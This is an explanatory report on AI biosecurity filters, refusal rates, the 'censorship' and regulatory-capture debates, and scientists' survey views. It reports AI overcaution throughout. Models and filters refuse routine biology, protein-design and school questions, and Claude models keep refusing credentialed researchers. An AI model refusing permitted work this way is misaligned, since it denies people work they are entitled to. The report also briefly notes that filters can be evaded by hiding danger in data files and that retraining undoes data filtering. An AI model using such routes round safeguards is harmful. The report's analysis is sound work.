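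Wintermute and colleagues found evidence that current filters are crude. The models that refused the most routine tasks also refused the most threats (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the models differ mainly in how strict they are. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model began work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 percent. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology.

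The study's design partly explains that result. The routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", and the writers kept obvious warning words out of the threats, so a filter that reads only text was almost bound to do badly. The tasks show that an attacker could get past a filter by hiding the danger in a data file, but not how often real attackers do so. The researchers also caution that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that a developer may reasonably set a stricter standard than a journal does.

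The researchers had hoped that models that reason about a task would do better than filters. When they asked agents to judge whether to accept a task rather than carry it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the threats, up from 13 percent. This gain is small, and it is based on few runs because the filters stopped so many tasks first.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. But Gemini still answered about a quarter of the prompts it should have refused, and the Claude models that refused more than 90 percent of those prompts also refused roughly a tenth or more of the harmless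 ones. Developers can evidently get from poor to fair safety with almost no effect on honest users, but none in these tests got from fair to very good without their models refusing more harmless questions.

SecureBio attributes Claude's refusals of harmless prompts to errors in judging borderline requests, because most of those prompts touched on risky subjects. RefusalBench suggests that the problem is wider. Its benign requests concern human proteins and no pathogens, yet the four Claude models refused 10 percent of those about predicting a protein's structure and 84 percent of those about designing enzymes. Anthropic would probably not call these refusals errors, since it now lists molecular design among the dual-use subjects that it deliberately blocks in Fable 5. If so, a more accurate filter would not help protein engineers, because Anthropic intends to block these requests.

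Telling the model who is asking does not help either. Weidener and colleagues repeated 36 requests under four different background instructions, one of which described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. Two Claude models still refused every borderline and dual-use request. It is sensible not to trust such a description, because anyone can type one, but this leaves real researchers with no option except a trusted access programme.

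### Anthropic's own figures

None of the three papers reports results for Fable 5, so the main numbers for that model come from Anthropic. At launch, the company said the safeguards acted in under 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers saw higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by deeplearning.ai, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8 percent of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

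These figures can all be right. If 4 percent of sessions involve biology and every one of them triggers the filter, the overall rate is 4 percent, but a biologist's rate is 100 percent. Anthropic chose the average over all customers, most of whom never ask about a virus. That average fairly describes the typical user's experience but is not useful for describing a biologist's.

A test published at seconds0.pages.dev put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5. Fable 5 blocked all 15 from high-school biology and 11 of 15 from virology, but none from mathematics or philosophy. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is tiny and the author is pseudonymous, but the results suggest that the threshold for blocking was low, which fits Anthropic's own account of the launch settings.

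The fallback to Opus 4.8 made this less of a problem for schoolwork, since that model handles such questions without trouble. It may not have helped professionals much. Opus 4.8 refused 57 percent of the benign requests in RefusalBench, so it could presumably also refuse a protein engineer's request that Fable 5 had already refused.

In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85 percent reduction in biology fallbacks that Anthropic had reported in August, and added that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions per session in cybersecurity. The biology reduction is large, but it counts all fallbacks, not only mistaken ones. If Fable 5 had been blocking nearly every biology question, about 15 in 100 would still fall back, and professional questions would make up much of that remainder. Anthropic says the new filter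 still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no catch rate. A filter that missed more harmful requests would also produce fewer fallbacks, so outsiders need both the fallback reduction and the catch rate to know whether the filter has improved.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. This is weak evidence because Perla earns money when customers spread their work across models, but it fits what several scientists have said about their own plans.

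### The question that open models answered

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 24 September 2026) describes a comparison that cost less than five dollars. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes the pathogen's DNA easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered.

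Quick gave Opus 5's answer 75 percent and the open-weight models' answers between 60 and 85. The two best answers came from open models running at the maximum effort setting. The cheaper of the two, from DeepSeek, cost five cents and took three and a half minutes. Opus 5 ran one setting lower, and none of the open models beat it at that setting. Quick wrote the only question and was the only grader, so the comparison is not enough to rank the models. It does show that at least one refusal by Anthropic's newer model protected nobody, since the company's previous model gave a good answer to the same question.

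Open models would probably have answered many dangerous questions too. In BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse. SecureBio's researchers did not check whether those answers were correct. They warn that one company's strict refusals offer little protection if an attacker can use a comparably capable model that refuses almost nothing. Critics of restriction make the same argument, but they want the strict companies to relax, while SecureBio wants every developer to adopt a common minimum standard.

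### How the same numbers serve both sides

An example with invented numbers helps explain why better measurements have not ended the dispute. Suppose a model receives one million biology requests, 10 of them harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

- Harmful requests caught: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Harmless requests blocked: 0.02 × 999,990 ≈ 20,000
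- Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught: 20,000 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 2,100

If the developer cut false flags by 85 percent, matching Anthropic's reduction in fallbacks, and still caught as many harmful requests, the filter would block about 3,000 harmless requests, or about 316 for each harmful one it caught.

Defenders and critics of the filter can both cite accurate figures. A defender can say that it stops 19 of every 20 harmful requests and allows 98 percent of honest ones, and that the update spared 17,000 honest requests without letting through any more harmful ones. A critic can say that more than 99.9 percent of the requests it blocked were honest, and that the figure is still 99.7 percent after the update.

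People disagree about how much harm false blocks do and how much catching a harmful request helps. If each false block wastes half an hour, the first filter wastes about 1,050 hours of legitimate work for each harmful request it catches, or roughly six months of one person's time. The improved filter wastes about 158 hours, or four weeks. Losing four weeks is well justified if the catch stops an epidemic. But most harmful requests would never lead to an attack, and a block does little to stop someone who can get the answer from an open model for five cents. Someone who expects only one catch in a million to matter has reason to want a much better or much narrower filter.

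The total also doesn't show whose requests were blocked. Twenty thousand blocked requests could be one each from 20,000 students or 50 each from 400 virologists. Since Anthropic does not count the virologists' requests as false flags, its own false-positive rate could fall to nearly zero while the virologists were blocked as often as before.

The share of requests that are harmful matters most in this example, and nobody outside the companies can estimate it. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 10, the improved filter would block only about three harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. If only one were harmful, it would block more than 3,000. Anthropic already stores Fable 5's prompts, so it could have reviewers read a random sample of the biology requests that its filter blocked and publish the share they judged harmful. That share would be better evidence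 of whether the filter's benefits justify its drawbacks than another percentage reduction in fallbacks.

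## How the framings spread in news, social media and politics

Most people learn about AI restrictions from headlines, podcasts and social media posts, not from tables of refusal rates.

### Loaded words

Calling a filter a "safeguard" assumes that there is a danger and that the filter reduces it. "Uplift" is more neutral because researchers can measure it, but a company that announces "significant uplift" without figures makes its claim sound measured without giving the measurement. "Trade-off" sounds as if somebody weighed both sides fairly, but in these disputes the developer did the weighing. Describing access as "trusted" compliments the people who get it and implies doubt about everyone else.

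That last term has spread to diplomacy. After the US export controls of June 2026, leaders at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their countries access to advanced models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

The critics' words are just as loaded. "Sabotage" implies intent to do damage, which fits the hidden weakening of Fable 5 much better than it fits an open refusal. "Anti-science" turns a complaint about one company's filter into a question of whether a person is for or against science. "Who decides?" is the fairest of these phrases because it is a real question, though the people who ask it usually have an answer in mind.

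*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, as writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it "too powerful to centralize". Sacks and Amodei therefore agree that the technology is extremely powerful, which people who dismiss the warnings as marketing doubt.

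### What the comparisons take for granted

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Axios' headline, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), is accurate but omits those conditions.

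People on every side of the dispute argue by comparison, and each comparison carries an assumption that its users seldom defend.

| Comparison | What its users take for granted | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Inspectors can find the danger before release | Aircraft mostly fail by accident, while the fear about biology is deliberate misuse |
| Drugs | A product is unsafe until its maker proves otherwise | A trial tests a drug for one use, but a model has countless uses |
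| Nuclear material | Only a state can decide who may hold it | Nobody can copy uranium, but anyone can copy an open-weight model |
| Textbooks | The information is already public | A textbook cannot spot a reader's mistake |
| Microscopes and other tools | Only the user is responsible for the result | A microscope does not suggest the next experiment |
| The driving licence office | Testing is mainly a queue | Licences exist because bad drivers kill people |

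The anonymous biologist who wrote for Cremieux attacks Amodei's comparisons. The biologist argues that India and Turkey control medicines more loosely than the United States and have not had mass deaths, and that air travel stayed safe after the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The airline example is weak because that law deregulated fares and routes, while the FAA continued to certify aircraft. A better point is that we remember the regulations that lasted and forget the ones that governments abandoned, such as the old American controls on cryptography.

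Amodei's drug comparison also conflicts with his complaint later in the essay that drug regulators typically take seven or eight years over a new medicine and that AI will "jam or overload" the system. He thinks AI itself needs more oversight, while the medicines it may help to invent need faster approval. The distinction is defensible, but the comparison let Sacks describe the whole proposal as an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, and then as a "DMV for AI", after the motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues.

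Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and would then need stricter rules than he was proposing. In a separate passage, which Cremieux's biologist quotes, he compared AI's effect on geopolitics to that of nuclear weapons. As the biologist acknowledges, Amodei did not liken access to Fable 5 to owning a warhead in either passage. But readers are likely to remember the weapons comparison without its qualification.

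Even the word "safety" may add to public fear of AI. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, recounts that by the 1930s American airlines kept mountains, night flights and maintenance crews out of their advertisements because each might make readers think of a crash. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television advertisement showing a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Sam Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino suggests that such messages reassure engineers and corporate buyers but frighten everybody else. The airline history makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and Amodei disputes it. He told critics in August that the public's dislike of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of companies like his was that they had not yet delivered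 the benefits they promised.

### The wording of refusals

Users also encounter the safety framing when chatbots refuse their requests. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language chatbots use to decline "unsafe" requests. The chatbots tended to apologise first and then make moral judgements, advising users about what was "important" and "not appropriate".

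For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Seventy percent gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave none, 6 percent cited the developer's rules and 1 percent said the model was unable to help. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models that the researchers compared over time, those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4 percent or fewer.

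The reason given for a refusal matters because it assigns responsibility. Citing rules places responsibility on the company, and the user may reasonably ask who wrote them. If the reason is ethical, responsibility falls on the person who asked, and an innocent user may feel accused. Li and colleagues did not test how users react, and some disapproval was appropriate because all their prompts were harmful.

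Li and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about what happened to the biologists. A separate filter stopped many of the biologists' requests with a fixed notice that cites policy and contains no accusation. Scientists have complained most about this kind of refusal. Li and colleagues encountered it in 2 percent of cases but left it out of their analysis, which provides the best figures on the tone of refusals.

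In an older study, *LLMs and the generation of “moderate speech”*, De Keulenaar (2024) put questions from 165 Reddit forums to eight models. On questions that moderation software scored as risky, the models took a firm position, either refusing or arguing back. On questions that were merely controversial, they shifted between neutral, diplomatic and academic tones and did not always take the same position twice. These results suggest why a blocked virologist finds the model so unyielding. Developers class virology as a risk, so the model responds firmly even to a question that other virologists would consider routine.

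### How different groups came to say "censorship"

Users of open-weight models have their own sense of "uncensored": a model that no longer refuses requests, whatever the subject. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) used software to sort Reddit posts about chatbots into themes, one of which covers users who want an "open-source, uncensored, or less-restricted alternative". The software merged these three different wishes, presumably because users often express them together.

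Biologists on OpenAI's forum used the word "censorship" to describe the blocking of research questions. Most of them wanted legitimate scientists to be able to get past the filter, rather than have it removed.

Robert Malone, a physician who did early work on mRNA and became a prominent critic of Covid-19 vaccines, approaches the subject with a distrust of health agencies. Malone News' *The AI They Don't Want You to Have* describes Anthropic's biology limits as part of a new doctrine under which governments and approved institutions keep powerful tools that the public may not use. Malone concludes that this arrangement is "a concentration of power". He argues that nobody should trust federal agencies to guard biological AI because they funded risky virus research and obstructed questions about it. He also accepts that the biological risks are real and asks why the government lets Anthropic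 build such models at all. A reader could take the essay as a case for fewer restrictions on users or for much tighter ones on developers.

American conservatives had already accused social media companies of censorship for removing posts about Covid-19, often under government pressure, and had extended the complaint to chatbots they considered left-wing. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies, and that autumn 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* covered Anthropic's attempt to reassure his administration. Some researchers also compare chatbot restrictions to social media moderation, but without a partisan aim. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats refusals as a form of content moderation and describes them as gatekeepers that carry moral judgements.

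After the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, Sacks combined the two complaints. He predicted on the All-In podcast that they would create a federal AI department whose officials would demand changes to models before approving them, and that these demands would concern "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought". He said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which reported his prediction, presented it in the headline as an existing plan. The proposals listed in the article concern safety tests, legal liability and powers to halt dangerous models, and none mentions misinformation. Sacks could still be right that officials would misuse such powers, which is a good reason to limit those powers by law to named dangers, as Amodei's proposal does.

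Sacks had nevertheless defended the Trump administration's own order against Anthropic's models in June, saying the next day that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". He can consistently treat a security order differently from control of opinions, but someone who thinks the state should never decide which models people may use would have objected to both.

The clearest contrast is with political censorship in Chinese models. Chinese rules require developers to restrict political content, and Chinese models decline politically sensitive questions more often than other models do, though the gap is smaller on milder questions. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found users complaining that DeepSeek's R1 model refused such questions or deleted its answers. Blocking questions about a massacre protects a government, whereas restricting questions about a virus is meant to protect the public. Calling both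 "censorship" gives the virus restrictions some of the bad reputation of the political ones. But people who do so are right that the mechanism is similar, since users can't see the rule or appeal against it in either case.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes the rules on its own industry to protect itself from competitors. Sacks hinted at this charge against Anthropic as early as May 2025. He said then that the dangers of AI were "legitimate things to worry about" but that the company exaggerated them, and that "there is an agenda here", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). On 14 October he made the accusation directly. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy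 based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that hurt start-ups. He was answering an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

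The charge can mean that Anthropic does not believe its own warnings, or that it believes them and would profit from the rules anyway. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) rejected the first version, concluding from years of covering corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The second version could still be true if they are sincere.

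Amodei answers the second version by saying that Anthropic tries to burden the largest companies and spare smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. This is a good answer for start-ups but a less convincing one for developers of advanced open-weight models, who cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it and so may be unable to meet a rule that Anthropic can. Amodei says he wants to leave room for such models, but the burden on them depends on how lawmakers write the details.

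Malone took up the argument in September 2026 with a historical example. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* points out that the large Chicago meatpackers did not oppose federal inspection in 1906. They had supported it since 1891 because it reassured European buyers, and they fought mainly over who would pay. The Treasury paid, and their smaller competitors had to comply with the same rules. This is a fair account of how incumbents can gain from regulation, but the same law can also protect the public, and Malone calls the meat inspection act a landmark of food safety. Theodore Roosevelt signed it on the same day as the Pure Food and Drug Act, which led to the FDA, Amodei's model.

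The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* added a more specific complaint about the evaluators in October. METR receives part of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also funds SecureBio, which made one of the refusal tests. These ties make outside checks less independent, which is a reason to want several outside evaluators with different funders, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

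In September, after Amodei called for slowing frontier AI through regulation and Altman agreed, Sacks proposed a test of Anthropic's motives. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to "go ahead", arguing that their two companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. He said they would earn goodwill if they slowed down, and that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

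The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November went some way towards passing the test, though the company also kept asking for legislation. The next day, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted the announcement and still treated the whole plan as a way for Anthropic and its friends to control the industry. Someone already convinced that the motive is commercial can explain a delay as easily as a refusal to delay. The delay is also only six weeks long, so a sceptic could reasonably be unimpressed.

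### Whether the warnings invited government control

Cremieux's biologist claims that Anthropic partly brought the June export controls on itself by describing its products as dangerous and asking for regulation, and writes that history shows the state, "once awakened, defies control". The timing seems to fit, because Amodei's essay appeared about two days before the order.

The order also had other causes. In Transformer's account, it began with findings by Amazon researchers, which reached the White House through a call with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Officials were already annoyed that Anthropic had given a South Korean company access to Mythos without telling them, and they had wanted control over releases for at least a month. In early May, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #167* that the White House had vetoed wider access to Mythos and that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser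 to Trump, had compared the new approach to the FDA. Hassett made that comparison weeks before Amodei's essay.

Anthropic's description of Mythos in April is more likely than the essay to have drawn the government's interest. Officials who had read that a model could break into every major operating system had reason to worry when somebody reported a gap in its safeguards. But the description was largely accurate about the skill that worried Anthropic most, and officials would probably have learned of that skill from their own tests. If Anthropic had said nothing, it might have delayed the government's interest, but it probably wouldn't have prevented it.

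Some people who want AI development to slow down also use the vocabulary of censorship. Mowshowitz, who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, called the new period "the prior restraint era". Prior restraint is a free-speech term that American academics used against the NSA in 1979.

Other critics drew different lessons from the same events. In an essay that Sacks endorsed, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "doom trolling", which means publishing grim forecasts and then going back to work on making them come true. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the companies had not been alarming enough and said that leaders who believed AI was dangerous should "visibly act like it". The biologist wanted Anthropic to warn less, while Newport and Soares wanted its conduct to match its warnings, but reporters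 could count all of them as part of one backlash.

### Counting the backlash

Much of what looks like widespread opinion comes from a few speakers. Bloomberg, The Decoder, 404 Media and Semafor all covered the accusation of fear-mongering in October 2025, and all of them were covering one post by Sacks. On 1 December 2026 an X account posted clips of Sacks, including one from the podcast of May 2025, and Freedom Bunker built an article on them the same day. Several reports on Fable 5's hidden limit quoted the same researchers, including Lambert, Howard and Ball. They are well informed, but their posts don't show how many customers agreed. The letter against the export controls, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, is better evidence of a shared view, at least within one profession. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how news outlets framed any of these disputes.

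The best measurement so far comes from Rahimzadeh and colleagues, who collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to label each post's attitude and themes, then compared equal periods before and after each new model's release. The attitude labels matched human labels well, but not perfectly, on a sample of 150 posts. Overall, 38 percent of posts were negative and 20 percent positive.

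A backlash is easy to see in these data. After OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, based on thousands of posts in each period. But those users were mainly angry about losing a model they liked and about worse performance, not about safety limits. DeepSeek's R1 had the worst reception, with a rise of 16 points. Some of those posts complained about political censorship, but the largest growth was in posts about missing features, failed access and comparisons with other models.

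In the study, the share of posts under "Perceived Limitations & Censorship" fell by 10.6 points after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, but this drop is probably an artefact. The label mixes censorship with any loss of ability, so a better model would reduce its share even if the filters stayed the same. Judging by the study's statistics, the label also dropped from roughly 550 posts to fewer than five, while a related label for frustration with moderation and refusals rose by 3.5 points. Complaints seldom disappear so completely. The software scored each post only against themes found in the same batch of posts, so it may have filed similar complaints under another name.

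Attitudes to Anthropic on Reddit improved over the same years. Negative posts fell from 49 percent of the total in late 2023 to 27 percent in late 2025, while positive posts rose from about 20 percent to 35 percent. Positive posts first outnumbered negative ones in the week of 20 October 2025, days after Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering, and continued to do so through the end of the data. Most of these users were writing about coding tools, so the accusation had little visible effect on them. Reddit users are more technical than the general public, and the same people post repeatedly, so these figures only describe enthusiasts.

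Some of those enthusiasts already suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening its models. When it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, one user advised others to save their results as proof for when the company quietly made the model worse. Later that month Anthropic acknowledged a fault that had lowered the model's quality for several days, and some users accused it of hiding how long the problem lasted. The data stop about five months before the release of Fable 5. Repeating the analysis for the weeks around that release would show whether anger over the hidden limit spread beyond the researchers affected by it.

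## What scientists and the public say in surveys

Surveys also reach people who would not post about a restriction, but the organisations that run them choose the questions. Nobody appears to have surveyed scientists about AI models refusing their requests. The closest evidence comes from surveys and interviews about dangerous research, AI tools for biology, and what researchers should publish.

### Life scientists on dangerous research

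In 2007 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed a sample of the association's life scientists. The official announcement of the results, *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), reports that most respondents wanted their professional societies to prescribe a code of conduct against misuse, and that only a minority supported more federal oversight. Respondents were more willing to accept government certification of researchers and limits on access to dangerous agents than government control of the knowledge research produces.

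By that standard, a filter that withholds an answer about viral replication is the kind of limit scientists like least. Trusted access is closer to certification, so they might mind it less, although a company does the certifying. These are extrapolations from a survey that predates ChatGPT by 15 years.

The respondents' view of the danger may partly explain their preference. They saw a potential but not overwhelming risk of a bioterror attack within five years, and most thought dual-use knowledge, tools or techniques were unlikely to contribute to one. Scientists who believe that have little reason to accept limits on knowledge, but they might answer differently if they became convinced that AI gives attackers real help.

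More respondents than the report's committee had expected said they had broken off collaborations, dropped projects or kept results to themselves because of dual-use worries. Many took these precautions while designing or first discussing the work. Ronald Atlas, who chaired the committee, thought this might be a sign of a responsible profession, but also that some scientists might be overreacting, for example by excluding foreigners from their laboratories. Outsiders cannot see this kind of self-restriction because it produces no notice or redacted paper.

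Fewer than half of the survey respondents who said they did dual-use research thought it fell into any of the seven categories of concern listed by the government's biosecurity board, which later reviewed the bird flu papers. Scientists evidently use "dual-use" more loosely than officials do, and many would presumably call their own work dual-use without thinking it dangerous. The committee warned that a low response rate made it hard to generalise from the results to all American life scientists.

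### Virologists on AI

For *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) asked virologists directly about AI. They approached 84 people, most of whom they found through published papers on virology policy, and interviewed 21 between May and July 2024. They analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists.

They asked each person whether any experiments should be off-limits on a computer. Almost everyone said there should be no fixed list. Some reasoned that the danger lies in physical experiments, which safety rules already cover. A few thought that researchers who work on certain pathogens should expect no privacy, or that some computer experiments make sense only in a controlled setting open to selected people. These conditions resemble the monitoring and trusted access that AI developers use, so the virologists who proposed them rejected forbidden topics but accepted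 some forms of control.

Many also doubted that AI could design a worse pathogen, arguing that nature is better at this than anyone and that scientists can't do it routinely. Most of those who said what evidence they would need wanted laboratory results. Interviewees were even more doubtful that chatbots could help novices plan experiments in detail. The trial by Hong and colleagues later supported some of that doubt, at least for beginners using 2025 models. Interviewees often expected their opinions to change.

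Most respondents did not know the methods, such as adversarial testing, that developers use to judge whether a model is dangerous, so their opinion of those tests carries less weight. This also suggests that in 2024 many of the people whose work the limits affect most were unaware of the tests developers used to justify the limits.

They most wanted a say in writing the rules. They typically preferred that policymakers involve experts on virology and AI during drafting rather than ask for comments on a finished text. The consultation Anthropic has described for its biology classifier came after Fable 5's launch.

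Twenty interviews can show which arguments virologists make, but not how common each one is. People who study virology policy probably also have stronger views about it than their colleagues do.

### Protein designers on the reasons they are given

Rosetta Commons is a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop or use software for designing proteins. In November 2024, some of its members ran a short survey for a comment to the US AI Safety Institute, then a government body that tested AI models. The survey received between 48 and 54 answers to each question, according to *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). About three-quarters of the responses came from a conference in Denmark, where the organisers displayed a code on the auditorium screen for people to scan.

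Roughly half of the respondents had seen at least one published article whose safety or security implications worried them. Their views varied widely on whether it is sometimes justified to limit access to protein design tools for safety or security reasons. But most said that developers who had actually imposed such limits had not justified them credibly.

A scientist can think that limits on AI models are sometimes right and still doubt a company's reasons for imposing them. Curtis and colleagues give two examples, both involving Google DeepMind. The company withheld the trained parameters of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of small changes in proteins, to "prevent their use in potentially unsafe applications". Some researchers doubted that this was the only reason. *Nature* then published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, without the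 code or the trained parameters. After scientists protested in an open letter, a DeepMind employee announced that the company would release the parameters within six months.

Many in the field took the quick change as a sign that the original reason had been a pretext for protecting a commercial advantage. A short delay is also consistent with staged release. A developer may learn in six months that a danger is smaller than it feared, but it has to tell people what it learned if it wants them to believe it. The comment therefore asks for transparency in decisions about biosecurity.

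A chatbot can check a user's words for signs of intent, but a protein design program receives only a sequence or a set of coordinates, so refusals make little sense there. Curtis and colleagues would rather strengthen the screening of DNA orders, because a design can do harm only if somebody makes the protein. They also warn that small academic groups may be unable to run identity checks on their users, so requiring them might make a tool unavailable to everybody.

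Nearly all respondents belong to a community that depends on open software, and people who dislike restrictions had more reason to take the survey. About 50 responses are too few to support a more precise claim than "most." The survey is still the most direct evidence that scientists doubt the reasons developers give for restrictions, and it predates the disputes of 2026 by more than a year.

### Machine-learning researchers during the GPT-2 release

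*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Of the 3,030 contacted, 524 answered in September and October 2019, during the dispute over OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-2. By then, OpenAI had released three versions of the model and was still holding back the largest.

Among the researchers surveyed, 84 percent said a high-level description of the methods must always be shared, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. The survey also found that 59 percent wanted research institutions to review work that might do harm before publication. OpenAI's decision to publish a paper on GPT-2 but withhold the full model was therefore much closer to the views of ordinary researchers than the angriest reactions suggested. The respondents answered a general question,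 though, and might have felt differently about GPT-2.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies, while Facebook was the least trusted American one. The accusation of a publicity stunt had therefore not made OpenAI less trusted than its peers by the autumn. But the researchers asked only once, so OpenAI might have been more or less trusted before February.

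### Scientists who ask for limits

Some of the strongest demands for restriction have come from biologists and biosecurity researchers. At a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists had drawn up safety rules for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent uses of AI such as making biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turned that request into a scheme of five Biosecurity Data Levels. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026 by an overlapping group, proposed that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data.

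Their argument starts from the finding that cheap retraining can undo the effects of filtering a model's training data. That retraining would be much harder if the most dangerous data were not freely available. The levels sort data by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern | The vast majority of biological data |
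| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Genomes and protein structures of those viruses |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | Measurements of how well a virus binds to the tissues of different species |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Transmission rates linked to particular variants |
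| 4 | What makes a variant of a possible pandemic virus worse than the known natural strain | Tests on variants shown to spread more easily or evade immunity |

Data at level 0 would carry no restrictions, and higher levels would have tighter controls. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems that hold the data. Approved scientists run their programs on these systems, and staff check the results before anything leaves. Medical researchers in England already work this way with patient records.

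More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general before anybody had proposed the framework's levels, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says that they endorsed the framework. Nobody has published a count of support for the levels. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on both papers, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

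Pannu also noted that, without expert guidance on which data are dangerous, some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Scientists who support data controls are therefore partly asking to take this decision away from companies. Their colleague Moritz Hanke told Euronews (2026) that limiting sensitive data to legitimate researchers might be "one of the most promising avenues for risk reduction" while anyone can download biological AI models. Data controls also benefit advocates of open models, because a developer has less reason to withhold a model when the data needed to make it dangerous are restricted.

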